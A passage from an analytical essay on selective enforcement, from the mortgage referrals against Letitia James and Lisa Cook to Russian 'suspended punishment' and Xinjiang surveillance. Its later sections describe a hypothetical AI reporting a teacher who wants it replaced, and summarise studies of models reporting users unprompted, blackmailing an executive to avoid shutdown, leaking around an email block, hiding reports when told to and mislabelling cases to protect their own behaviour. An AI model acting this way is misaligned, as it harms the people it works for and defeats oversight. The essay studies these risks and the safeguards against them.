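The insurance referrals rested on even weaker leads. Fox News' *Trump admin makes new criminal referrals to DOJ* reports that the Florida referral cited social media posts by Mike Davis, a lawyer and Trump ally. Pulte wrote that, based on a post, James might have told the insurer that a house would be empty for five months a year when her niece lived there year-round. Home insurance is also well outside the FHFA's usual work. Trump shared an article about the referrals the same day, according to Straight Arrow's *Trump’s top housing officials attempts to prosecute NY AG Letitia James again*. James's lawyer accused the administration of trying to "rename, refile, and repeat baseless allegations".

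In August 2026 an appeals court found that another prosecutor pursuing James, in northern New York, was also serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed her, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* (2026). The government has now lost twice on whether the prosecutors pursuing her held their posts lawfully. No trial jury has heard any of the allegations, but James has spent well over a year defending herself.

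### The attempts to remove Lisa Cook

In 2021, Cook took out mortgages on a house in Michigan and a flat in Georgia about two weeks apart. Pulte said she had claimed each as her principal residence. Her lawyers reply that her Michigan declaration was correct and that she described the Georgia flat as a vacation home when she applied for the loan, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026).

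If the lawyers are right, comparing the two final mortgage documents would reveal the discrepancy but miss the best evidence against fraud. The application papers would show that the lender knew the flat was a vacation home, which would have made it hard to deceive on that point. Someone looking for a violation might stop at the discrepancy and never read those papers.

Trump tried to fire Cook in August 2025, days after Pulte's accusation. A president may remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause", and Cook sued. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court let her stay in office while the lawsuit continued. The court held five to four that the president must give a governor notice of the allegations and a chance to respond, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) and later press reports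 explain. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's statement that the government's position would turn protection from removal into "at-will employment".

The court did not decide whether a false statement on an old mortgage form could be cause for removal. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes that the majority deliberately left the meaning of "cause" open. The court also said Trump could try again if he followed a fair procedure.

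He did so within weeks. The White House wrote to Cook in August 2026 to say that the president was considering dismissing her. She replied with a letter denying "intentional wrongdoing" (Volkova, 2026, *Cook denies 'intentional wrongdoing' as Trump seeks ouster*). In October Trump set up a committee of three administration officials to decide whether there was cause to dismiss her, and it scheduled a closed hearing for December 14.

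On November 17 Cook's lawyer said she would not attend the hearing unless the procedure changed. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports his complaint that she had to hand over her documents at once, while the White House could withhold its own until seven days before the hearing. He also objected that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, was on the committee after already commenting on the case. The White House had warned that the committee might "draw adverse inferences" if she stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). HMRC's Child Benefit checks had a similar weakness, since a claimant's silence counted against her.

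Whether anyone acts on the discrepancy may depend on politics. Democrats won the Senate in November, which would make it harder for Trump to get a replacement for Cook approved. Her mortgage papers had not changed, but one analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump's bid to remove Lisa Cook faces fresh hurdle* thought the administration might now hesitate to fire her.

### Pulte's defence

Pulte says he is rooting out fraud in the mortgage market (Taylor and Prentice, Reuters, 2026, *Exclusive-Trump appointee Bill Pulte’s housing agency obstructed watchdog, report says*). Some of his agency's work supports that claim. By early September 2026, it had barred 51 people that year from doing business with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, more than in any previous full year (Martinez, 2026, *Pulte, FHFA fraud crackdown heightens counterparty vetting risks*). The agency has also asked Congress for wider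 powers to pursue and refer fraud (Sinnock, 2026, *FHFA requests power to pursue fraud more directly*).

These facts show that the agency acts against people who aren't politicians, but not how Pulte chose the politicians. Its programme for barring people mostly covers those whom a court has already convicted or another authority has penalised, so a bar normally follows somebody else's investigation.

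Other decisions are hard to reconcile with a general campaign against fraud. In autumn 2026 Pulte cut most of the budget of the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The office's acting head said he would have to lay off about 40 criminal investigators. Pulte said the office cost too much compared with those at other agencies. The magazine Mother Jones, which is openly critical of Pulte, reports that the office's investigators had helped secure more than 1,200 convictions. The watchdog has also accused the FHFA of refusing to hand over records it needed for its reviews. The FHFA denies this, and told Taylor and Prentice that it had answered 56 document requests for three recent reviews alone.

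Mother Jones, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Pulte looked into the mortgages of Todd Blanche, a Republican who is now Attorney General, after Blanche criticised his pursuit of Democrats. If this is true, it answers the charge that Pulte examined only Democrats, but it strengthens the more general charge against him, because he examined someone's loans after a quarrel. The Government Accountability Office is investigating whether Pulte misused his position to get mortgage information about Trump's opponents. It had not published its findings at the time of the Mother Jones article.

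### When many people have the same discrepancy

In September 2025 ProPublica reported that three members of Trump's cabinet (Lori Chavez-DeRemer, Sean Duffy and Lee Zeldin) each had mortgages that described different homes as a principal residence. That December it reported that Trump had signed two such mortgages in Florida, seven weeks apart in 1993 and 1994, and appeared to have rented out both houses. The administration denied that anyone had done anything wrong.

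The denials may well be correct. A standard mortgage asks the borrower to move in within 60 days and stay for a year, and lenders agree to exceptions, so someone can honestly sign two of these promises within a fairly short time. Trump's loans were also decades too old to prosecute, because the time limit for bank fraud is ten years. ProPublica's reporting establishes that the discrepancy is common enough to appear three times in one cabinet. The Philadelphia Fed study of borrowers who misstated their plans to live in a home is further evidence that it is common.

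This changes what we can infer from a referral. Suppose 1,000 officials have mortgages, 100 of them have a pair of documents like Cook's, and an agency refers one of those 100 to prosecutors. The discrepancy in her paperwork separates her from the 900 who have none, but it can't explain why the agency picked her over the other 99 with the same discrepancy. Something else about her has to explain that, such as the size of the loan, the strength of the evidence of intent, or whom she had angered. If she had been the only one of the 1,000 with such a discrepancy, it would have been enough to explain the referral.

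A referral may be accurate even if the agency chose its target improperly. Disputing the documents' contents will not reveal why the agency examined them.

Prosecutors have legitimate reasons to prefer famous defendants. A case in the news may deter thousands of other people. Federal courts have accepted this reasoning in cases against well-known tax protesters. But deterrence would justify charging prominent people of either party, so it can't justify choosing them for their politics.

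### What a defendant has to prove

Selective prosecution means charging a person for an impermissible reason, such as race or political speech, while leaving similar offenders alone. Someone who committed the offence can still raise it as a defence, because it concerns how the government chose whom to charge.

*Wayte v. United States* (1985) set the standard for claims of selective prosecution based on political speech. David Wayte had refused to register for a possible military draft and had written to the government to say so. Hundreds of thousands of other young men had also failed to register, but the government prosecuted only men who had reported themselves or been reported by others, and who still didn't register when given another chance. The men it charged were therefore nearly all vocal opponents of the draft.

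The Supreme Court ruled against Wayte. It said a defendant must prove both that the policy had a discriminatory effect and that officials intended that effect. Knowing that the policy would fall mainly on protesters did not prove that officials adopted it to punish protest. The government also had practical reasons for the policy, since the men's letters made them easy to find and were strong evidence that they had deliberately not registered. The government described the policy as a stopgap until it could compare registration lists with other government records to find the men who had kept quiet. Cross-referencing would have made enforcement fairer here, because it would have found those men as well as the protesters.

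*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made the defence much harder to use. Several black defendants in Los Angeles, charged with dealing crack cocaine, asked for the prosecutors' files on how they chose cases. They produced a list of all 24 crack cases that the federal public defender's office had closed in 1991, every one with a black defendant. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough even to get the files, because the list didn't identify anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't.

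The statistical objection is sound, because whether 24 black defendants out of 24 is suspicious depends on who could have been charged. The majority cited figures showing that more than 90% of people sentenced for dealing crack were black. If 90% of the people who could have been charged were black, and the cases were independent, all 24 defendants would be black about 8% of the time. Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that 65% of people who had used crack were white. If dealers had the same racial makeup as users, at most 35% would be black, and the chance would be less than one in a billion.

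Neither figure measured the right group. One covered users rather than dealers, and the majority's covered only people the government had already prosecuted, so it would have been just as high whether or not prosecutors had chosen cases fairly. The defendants were asking for the files that might have settled the matter. In effect, a defendant needs evidence about people the government left alone before getting the government's own evidence about them. The court suggested that the Los Angeles defendants could have looked for dealers of other races in state court records, but that works only if someone else has already caught comparable dealers.

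James would have had an unusually strong claim of discriminatory intent. In September 2025 Trump named her in a social media post demanding that the Attorney General act against his adversaries, and prosecutors indicted her within weeks. To show discriminatory effect, she could have pointed to the cabinet members ProPublica reported on, but the comparison would have been imperfect because her indictment concerned renting out a second home, while the reporting on them concerned two principal homes. A judge following *Armstrong* strictly might have wanted comparisons with borrowers who had done what James allegedly did.

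### A survey of past charges

The Supreme Court has been somewhat more flexible with people who sue over an arrest. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), it held that someone who claims the police arrested him for his speech will usually lose if they had probable cause. It made an exception for a plaintiff with objective evidence that the police don't normally arrest people for the same thing. The court's example was jaywalking, which is common but rarely leads to an arrest. If officers arrest a jaywalker who has been loudly criticising the police, probable cause should not end his lawsuit.

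*Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) tested this exception. Sylvia Gonzalez, a 72-year-old council member in Castle Hills, Texas, had supported a petition to remove the city manager. At a council meeting, the petition ended up in her binder, which she said was an accident. The police investigated, and she went to jail on a charge of tampering with a government record, which prosecutors later dropped.

Gonzalez could not name anyone who had walked off with a petition and escaped arrest, because nobody keeps a list of such people. Instead, she surveyed ten years of tampering charges in the county. Most involved forged identity documents, such as driving licences and green cards, and none resembled her case. An appeals court said she needed specific examples of people the police had let go. The Supreme Court disagreed and accepted the survey as a permissible kind of evidence.

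Gonzalez's argument assumes that the conduct is common. In ten years, other people in the county must have put an official paper in the wrong bag. The police probably don't treat it as a crime if they charged none of them. The inference would be much weaker for conduct so unusual that she might have been the first to do it. The ruling concerns civil lawsuits over arrests, so a criminal defendant who wants dismissal still has to satisfy *Armstrong*.

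A program that finds discrepancies can also produce the comparison that *Armstrong* requires. Suppose it searches the public mortgage records of every senior official and finds 200 with the same discrepancy, 100 from each party. An agency then refers six of them, all from one party. If party had nothing to do with it, the chance that all six would come from that party is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196 × 195),

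or about 1.4%. A defence lawyer could then ask the agency what else those six had in common. A modest budget would now pay for such a search, which ProPublica's reporters did for a much smaller group.

Public records would give the lawyer only part of the evidence. Deeds show what borrowers signed, but the lender keeps the emails and application forms that show what it knew. The agency could reply that its six were the worst cases, and outsiders couldn't check that without the private files. Elzayn and colleagues could measure racial gaps in tax audits because they had the returns of both the people the IRS had audited and those it hadn't.

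The agency would also leave less evidence of selection if it searched more selectively. If it ran a program over every borrower, the results would list everyone with the same discrepancy, and a court could order the agency to hand over that list. If it searched only people it had already picked, no such list would exist.

### Punishment held in reserve

A government that can find a violation by almost anyone can benefit from that without prosecuting many people. In *How Russia Really Works* (2006), Alena Ledeneva, who studies informal power at University College London, describes how this worked. Russian businesses in the 1990s faced so many taxes and regulations, some contradictory, that owners commonly said they couldn't obey them all and survive. They kept two sets of accounts, paid wages in cash and moved money through shell companies. The authorities knew about this in general and usually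 tolerated it.

Ledeneva calls the result "suspended punishment". Everyone has broken a formal rule and could be punished for it, but the authorities punish only those who also break an unwritten rule. A factory owner might evade tax safely for years, then face inspectors the week after he backs the wrong candidate for governor. The inspectors find real violations, but his competitors have committed the same ones and understand that he is being punished for backing that candidate.

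Many observers think the Russian state chose the oil company Yukos as a target before it looked for violations. The company's owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had financed opposition parties before police arrested him in 2003, and the state then broke up the company with enormous tax claims. Other Russian companies had also cut their taxes through firms registered in low-tax regions. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the company's rights in several ways, but it rejected the discrimination complaint because Yukos hadn't shown that other companies were in a comparable position. The *Armstrong* defendants had lost for much the same reason.

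Keith Darden, an American political scientist, found a more organised version in Ukraine under President Leonid Kuchma, who governed from 1994 to 2005. In *Blackmail as a Tool of State Domination* (2001), Darden argues that officials and businesspeople were free to be corrupt, state agencies gathered evidence of what they did, and the president's circle used the evidence to make them obey. He argues that corruption, usually taken as a sign of a weak state, made Kuchma's state stronger because an official with a criminal file could not safely refuse an order.

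Much of his evidence comes from recordings that a bodyguard said he had secretly made in Kuchma's office. In one conversation from before the 1999 presidential election, Kuchma appears to tell the head of the tax service to have local bosses warned that they could go to prison unless they delivered enough votes. Kuchma's side disputed the recordings, so they don't conclusively prove that he gave any particular order. They are better evidence of how the system generally worked, because they fit what was publicly known about the tax service's treatment of opponents.

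A violation gives the president the most control over an official before anyone prosecutes it. Once the official is in prison, the president can no longer threaten him with it. The files have to cover many people, including loyal ones, because the president may need to control a current ally later. Keeping the files up to date took many inspectors, and automated reading could do this kind of work at lower cost.

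The threat also has to be believable. Kuchma could rely on prosecutors and judges who mostly did as he wished. In the United States, two grand juries refused to indict James, and a person who expects a fair hearing has less reason to give in. The threat weakens when people expect the ruler to lose power. In late 2004, as huge crowds protested against a rigged presidential election, many Ukrainian officials and members of parliament stopped supporting Kuchma's chosen successor.

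### The police file in Xinjiang

Ledeneva and Darden describe states that needed a real violation to act against someone, even if everyone had committed one. In China's Xinjiang region, by contrast, police built files on most of the population and used them to detain people who had broken no law.

The files belong to a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with it and reverse engineered the code with help from Cure53, a German security firm. According to its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), officials entered details ranging from a person's blood type and height to the colour of their car. The platform added information from checkpoints, cameras and other sources, then flagged people for officials to investigate.

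The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who had recently returned from abroad, collected money for mosques with "enthusiasm" or seldom spoke to their neighbours. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the VPNs people use to get round censorship. Using too much electricity could prompt an official to visit and ask for an explanation.

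Most of this behavior was lawful, and Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the surveillance had no basis in Chinese law. The programming was simple. Many of the rules had the form "if A, then B", such as "if the person driving a car is not its registered owner, investigate the driver." The police needed a great deal of data and many officials to collect it, but nothing like a modern language model.

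In one week of June 2017, the platform picked out more than 24,000 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent about 15,700 of them, nearly two-thirds, to what the government called education and training. Former detainees describe the facilities as prison camps. China says they were vocational schools that protected the region from terrorism.

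In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 people detained in Aksu prefecture after the platform flagged them. It found that the vast majority had done nothing illegal. Some had studied the Quran without permission or repeatedly switched off their phones.

Xinjiang's police could skip most of the six conditions because officials could send people to camps without a trial. The police did not need a broken rule, proof of intent or evidence that a court would accept. Of the 24,000 people flagged in that week of June 2017, they placed only 706, about 3%, in criminal detention.

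## An AI system as the one who searches and reports

Officials designed the Xinjiang platform and decided what it should look for. A misaligned AI might instead search people's records for its own purposes, such as weakening someone who stood in its way.

Suppose the teacher who rented out her spare room also sits on the committee that oversees her school's AI system, and she wants the school to replace that system. The system can read everything on the staff's work laptops, including her messages to the tenant about "the June money". It sends the tax authority a short, accurate list of the payments. If the authority opens an enquiry, she may be too busy or embarrassed to press for the replacement.

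To do this, the system needs:

- access to her records, which an office assistant may already have for its ordinary work
- a reason to pick her, such as a goal that she is obstructing
- a channel, such as an email account, a web form or a person willing to pass on a message
- an authority that acts on what it receives

The system doesn't need the power to punish anyone or to prove the case, because the tax authority can already impose penalties and demand the bank statements itself.

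### Why a true report is hard to guard against

A true accusation is harder to fight than a false one. If the system had invented the rent, the teacher could disprove it with her bank statements, and the authority might start asking who had sent the note. But checking a true note only confirms it. She also has little legal recourse against the sender, because truth is normally a defence to defamation, and the offence of misleading the authorities normally requires a falsehood.

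The note doesn't look malicious either. Tax authorities ask the public to report evasion, and an honest whistleblower would write much the same thing. To tell a malicious note from an honest one, someone would have to know whose violations the system had read about but not reported, and that information isn't in the note.

A defence of selective prosecution would probably fail too, because the official who receives the note may not know that she opposed an AI system.

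### Models that report people

Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, tested how readily AI agents report the people they work for. Their benchmark, SurveilBench, uses invented workplaces in companies, education and policing. In 303 scenarios, there are five documents with evidence of something an agent might report, five routine documents such as newsletters, and a contact list that can include managers, regulators and journalists. Another 27 scenarios contain nothing to report.

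Ninety of the 303 concern serious public harm, such as a company playing down fires in its home batteries. Another 105 concern workplace matters, such as a police officer looking up a licence plate as a favour. The other 108 concern personal conduct, much of it legal, such as hunting for another job, running errands in working hours or supporting a political cause.

The researchers asked ten models to summarise the documents and gave them tools for sending email and writing files. In the baseline test, they told the models to act according to their values but did not ask them to report anything. Six of the ten still reported somebody. Four did so in a small share of scenarios, GLM 5.1 in more than 35%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%.

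The researchers give a much lower range in their abstract, where they write that several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, report users in "at least 3–30% of cases". Their detailed results support the higher figures, which are the share of runs in which a model sent at least one email reporting something. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in every run that concerned public harm or a workplace matter.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reported people for personal conduct. In those scenarios, it emailed a government body about the employee in 61% of runs and emailed the media in 24%. A model that reports people for job hunting or political activity is reporting more than violations, and most authorities would have no use for such a report.

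In 36% of the runs on personal conduct, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the monitoring itself, telling a government body that the employer was watching its staff. One email had the subject line "workplace oversight and surveillance report". GLM 5.1 and two other models also did this, but in fewer than 1% of runs. An employer who sets up an agent to watch its workers therefore can't be sure whom the agent will report.

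Reporting rose sharply when the researchers instructed the models to do it, as an employer might. Nine of the ten models reported something in 75–97% of scenarios, while GPT 5.4 mini stayed below 20%. The instructions cost less than $12 to prepare and worked on most of the other models, although the researchers had tuned them on only one. The researchers give totals for personal conduct for five models, which reported it to someone inside the organisation in 46–84% of runs. Two-thirds of the personal conduct scenarios concerned the employee's loyalty or beliefs, which someone looking for opponents would want to know.

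Most of the instructed models sent no reports about the 27 clean scenarios, and the others sent reports in fewer than 10% of them. This is weak evidence of precision, because the researchers used the same 27 scenarios to tune the instructions. The benchmark is also unlike an ordinary office, since more than 90% of its scenarios contain something to report.

Jeong and colleagues also tried this with Claude Cowork, an office agent that Anthropic sells. They played both a student and an academic adviser who controlled the agent's settings. When the student asked for a summary of what needed doing, the agent found a job offer among the files and told the adviser about it. Jeong and colleagues add that there is no evidence yet of anyone using agents this way in real life.

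### How much the results depend on the test

Two earlier benchmarks cover only serious wrongdoing. The developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, which has four scenarios. Willison (2025) explains in *How often do LLMs snitch?* that Browne was following up Anthropic's finding that Claude 4 might contact the authorities about wrongdoing if its instructions told it to "take initiative". WhistleBench has five scenarios and varies details such as the moral language in the instructions and the tools the model can use.

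Jeong and colleagues ran four models on both benchmarks. They also used real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. This table shows how often each model emailed a government body without an instruction to report:

| Model | SurveilBench, public harm | WhistleBench | SnitchBench | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
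| GLM 5.1 | 20% | 83% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 52% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 20% | 89% | 14% |

The rates in the SurveilBench column are somewhat too low because they count only messages to government bodies on the contact list, and the models often wrote to other addresses. Even so, the differences are large. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved consistently across the tests, but the other models hardly did, although the researchers describe the models' behaviour as consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the government in most runs on SnitchBench and in none on the Enron emails. A rate from any one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would report people in a real office.

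Reporting rates can also change between versions of a model. In July 2025 Browne claimed that Grok 4 would always email the authorities if it suspected wrongdoing, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*. The later Grok 4.3 reported nobody in SurveilBench's baseline test.

In all these benchmarks, the model finds the evidence while doing another task and is not in conflict with the person it reports. The tests therefore measure how readily it reports, but not whether it would target an opponent.

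### Private facts as leverage

Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments gave models a reason to act against somebody. Sixteen models each played Alex, an assistant that controlled a fictional company's email. Alex could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, Alex's instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction.

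Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80. When the researchers removed the clash of goals and left only the threat of replacement, Opus 4's rate fell to 86% and GPT-4.1's to about zero. When they removed both, none of the models blackmailed him, so access to damaging facts was not enough by itself to lead to blackmail, at least in this setting.

Unlike the method described here, blackmail relies on a threat, which is itself a crime and leaves Kyle with proof. But some models revealed the affair without threatening him. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Kyle's wife and falsely claimed that company policy required it to notify her. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole staff, reasoning that the news could damage Kyle's credibility and perhaps get him fired. If the emails had revealed undeclared income instead of an affair, a report to the tax authority could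 have served the same purpose.

Anthropic deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals. It also acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have hinted that the model should connect them. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed Kyle in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate in the main version from 96% to 37%.

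### What newer models do

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in new simulations. In one, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In some runs it helped him, and in others it refused. In one run it passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. The founder told it to stop, but it later warned the investors while he was away.

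The model accurately reported apparent fraud, but it did so without permission. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue. Google has published no comparable rules for Gemini.

In another simulation, the model worked at an AI company that was misreporting a safety result. Models sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs. But in an earlier run, the company's systems blocked Claude Opus 4.5 from emailing outsiders, so it gave evidence to a nervous junior employee, told her which outside channels she could use, and drafted a message for her to post. Blocking outgoing email is therefore only a partial safeguard if the system can talk to people who have their own email.

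Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to searching a chosen person's records. In one run, it searched the files of a user's ex-wife to build a dossier for a settlement, then erased the paper trail. In another, it retrieved a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member. Both users had a reason to want the information, so these runs show the model helping with someone else's search rather than starting its own.

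Anthropic has since reported that its models do much better on its original blackmail tests. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise that it was being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. It targeted someone who had obstructed it, but it relied on publicity instead of reporting a violation to an authority. There is no known case of an AI system using the whole method.

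### Agents that enforce the law themselves

If governments handed enforcement to AI agents, an AI system could act on violations itself instead of having to get someone else to act. Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that this could happen gradually. Agents might start by looking for tax evasion, or by watching traffic cameras and issuing fines. Human officials who do this work have some discretion about whom to pursue. As agents become more capable, governments may give them that discretion too, letting them decide "which laws to enforce, how, and against whom".

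Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, also suggests that agents working at superhuman speed could enable "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities discover and penalise even the most minor violations. He thinks this would suppress civil disobedience. It could also obstruct legal reform, because people who want to challenge a law might face penalties before a court hears them.

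If agents fined everyone for every violation, opponents would fare no worse than supporters, and voters would probably demand the repeal of many petty rules. An agent is more useful against opponents if it can see everyone's violations but acts on only a few, as in the suspended punishment that Ledeneva described in Russia.

Kolt considers who might control that choice. Companies could direct the agents they build to enforce the laws that suit their business and ignore others. Authoritarian governments could use agents to stifle dissent. If people lost control of the agents, the agents might direct enforcement themselves in ways nobody could predict. They could also be lenient in enforcing rules that constrain them, such as regulations on the cryptocurrency they use to trade. Because many agents are likely to run on the same few models, one model's bias could affect several agencies at once.

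Kolt acknowledges that part of his account is speculation, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of it is. The argument would be weaker if a government required an official to approve every penalty. But that official would need time and evidence to disagree with the agent, and HMRC's staff had little evidence of that kind when they suspended Child Benefit payments.

### What stands in the way

Refusals protect people from some searches. Four of the ten models reported nobody in SurveilBench's baseline test. OpenAI's service also blocked its models from processing 35 of the 303 scenarios, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. But instructions overcame most of this reluctance. Refusals also offer no protection when the system picks the target itself, because nobody has made a request for it to refuse.

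Logs are more promising, since an email to a tax authority normally leaves a record. An employer could also ask the system what it had done. When Jeong and colleagues asked four models whether they had contacted anyone, the models' answers were always accurate. But when the models were instructed to hide their reports, they disclosed fewer than 10% of them. The log is therefore more reliable than the model's answer, provided that the system can't edit the log.

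A log also helps only if somebody reads it, and users may have no reason to, because reporting barely affects the work they asked for. In the scenarios about public harm, sending a report by email lowered the quality of the models' summaries by less than two points out of 100. Companies can use another AI model to check the logs, but that model may be biased in favour of the behaviour it is checking for. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label cases in which Claude had disobeyed an instruction on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when it was told that the right one would help train such disobedience out of future models. Its error rate fell to 17% when it was told that the wrong label would have that effect, and to 7% when the researchers defined disobedience more strictly. A checker biased against tax evasion might likewise fail to flag a model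 that reported the teacher.

Employers can prevent some of this by limiting what an agent can read and what it can do alone. Anthropic recommends requiring human approval for actions that can't be undone, and comparing the information a model can access with what the people it deals with need to know. The school's system could not have reported the teacher if it had lacked access to her personal messages or had needed a colleague's approval for every email to an outside body.

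Authorities might also ignore the report. Investigators already have more leads than they can check, and a summer's rent is a small matter. Suppose an authority acts on 2% of such tips. If the system reported ten different violations by the teacher, each to a different authority, there would be an 18% chance that at least one authority would act, assuming they decide independently. An employer or a local newspaper receives fewer tips and may take more interest, so the system might do better to write to them.

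Repeated reports against the same group would eventually form a pattern. Suppose an office has 100 people, any of whom the system could report for something, and ten of them have criticised it. If it picked people at random, a single report would name a critic 10% of the time, so one such report proves nothing. The chance that five reports about different people would all name critics is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96),

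or about one in 300,000. Even if the system also reported five people who had never criticised it, the chance of finding at least five critics among the ten would be only about one in 1,500.

Only someone who could see all the reports would notice the pattern. If the system sent five reports to five different authorities, each authority would have one accurate tip about one person. The employer's log might be the only place where all five reports appeared together, and it might also show whose violations the system had read about but not reported.

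## Legal and technical limits on combining records

Few laws on personal records distinguish between a search that starts from an offence and one that starts from a person. Most protect certain kinds of record or restrict what one agency may pass to another. How far they would protect the teacher therefore depends on which records the searcher wants, who holds them and whether the searcher works for the government.

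### When harmless facts add up to a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so the police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. But courts have traditionally held that looking at what anyone can see is not a search. On that view, the police could compile a long file on a person's public movements without a warrant. Under the competing mosaic theory, the whole file is more private than the individual facts in it.

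In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could refuse to give a reporter and a press freedom group its summary of a businessman's arrests and convictions. The events had once been public, but the court reasoned that finding them in courthouses and police stations around the country is much harder than reading them in one place. The term "practical obscurity" comes from this decision. The ruling protected the businessman only from outsiders, because the FBI already had the file and could go on using it.

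In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court applied the theory to the police. Officers had used GPS for four weeks, without a valid warrant, to track the car of Antoine Jones, whom they suspected of dealing cocaine. The court reasoned that anyone could have seen one of his trips but nobody would have seen them all, and that a month of trips can show whether a man goes to church, drinks heavily or is having medical treatment. It held that the tracking as a whole was a search.

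Judge David Sentelle disagreed, arguing in a passage quoted by Lawfare that a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". But facts about a person don't combine by simple addition. In record linkage, details that each fit many people can together identify one.

The government itself uses the mosaic idea to justify keeping its own records secret. David Pozen, an American law professor, described in a 2005 Yale Law Journal article how agencies refuse to release harmless-looking documents because an enemy might piece them together. He thought judges accepted this argument too readily, since it is almost impossible to disprove. Sentelle had accepted it himself in 2003, when he wrote the decision that let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained after the September 11 attacks. The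 legal tests in the two cases differ, but if combining facts can reveal something useful to a terrorist, it can probably do the same for the police.

The Supreme Court upheld the result in Jones's case in *United States v. Jones* (2012), on the narrow ground that the police had physically attached a device to the car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that long-term tracking invades privacy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's suggestion that people may expect privacy in "the sum of one's public movements". In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority held that the police had searched a robbery suspect by getting seven days of location records from his phone company. The Court did not say whether the police could have gotten records for fewer days without a warrant.

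In *The mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2012) predicted this kind of gap. Judges had always assessed each step of an investigation separately. To assess the steps together, they would have to decide how many days of tracking count as a search, whether to consider camera footage together with GPS data, and whether two agencies' observations belong to the same search. Police need those answers before they start. Kerr also warned that court rulings could make it harder for legislators to write better rules.

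Slobogin, in *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society*, replied that legislators could write the mosaic theory into a statute and pointed out that it might also apply to the government's mining of records. A response from the Cato Institute called Kerr's objections forceful but argued that some shift towards the theory would be necessary, because technology makes it easy to monitor people to a degree that used to cost too much.

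### What *Chatrie* protects and what it leaves out

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia after talking on a mobile phone nearby. The police got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to reveal which phones were in an area at a certain time. Google searched more than 500 million accounts and found 19 inside a 150-metre circle during the hour around the robbery. The police got two hours of location data for nine of them, and then three names. One was Okello Chatrie, who was convicted of the robbery. The other two apparently had nothing to do with it, according to *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026).

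An appeals panel decided that the police had not searched Chatrie. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes its reasoning that the government had only an "individual trip viewed in isolation", which revealed little about his habits. The mosaic theory was devised to protect people like Chatrie, but it worked against him here because two hours of data were too little to reveal a pattern.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three. The majority said that even two hours of data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that constitutional protection applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". It also questioned how a time allowance would work, asking whether police who could freely take six hours of data could request six more after a half-hour gap. Kerr had raised similar problems with the mosaic theory, but *Brief of Professor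 Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government and argued that getting the records was probably not a search.

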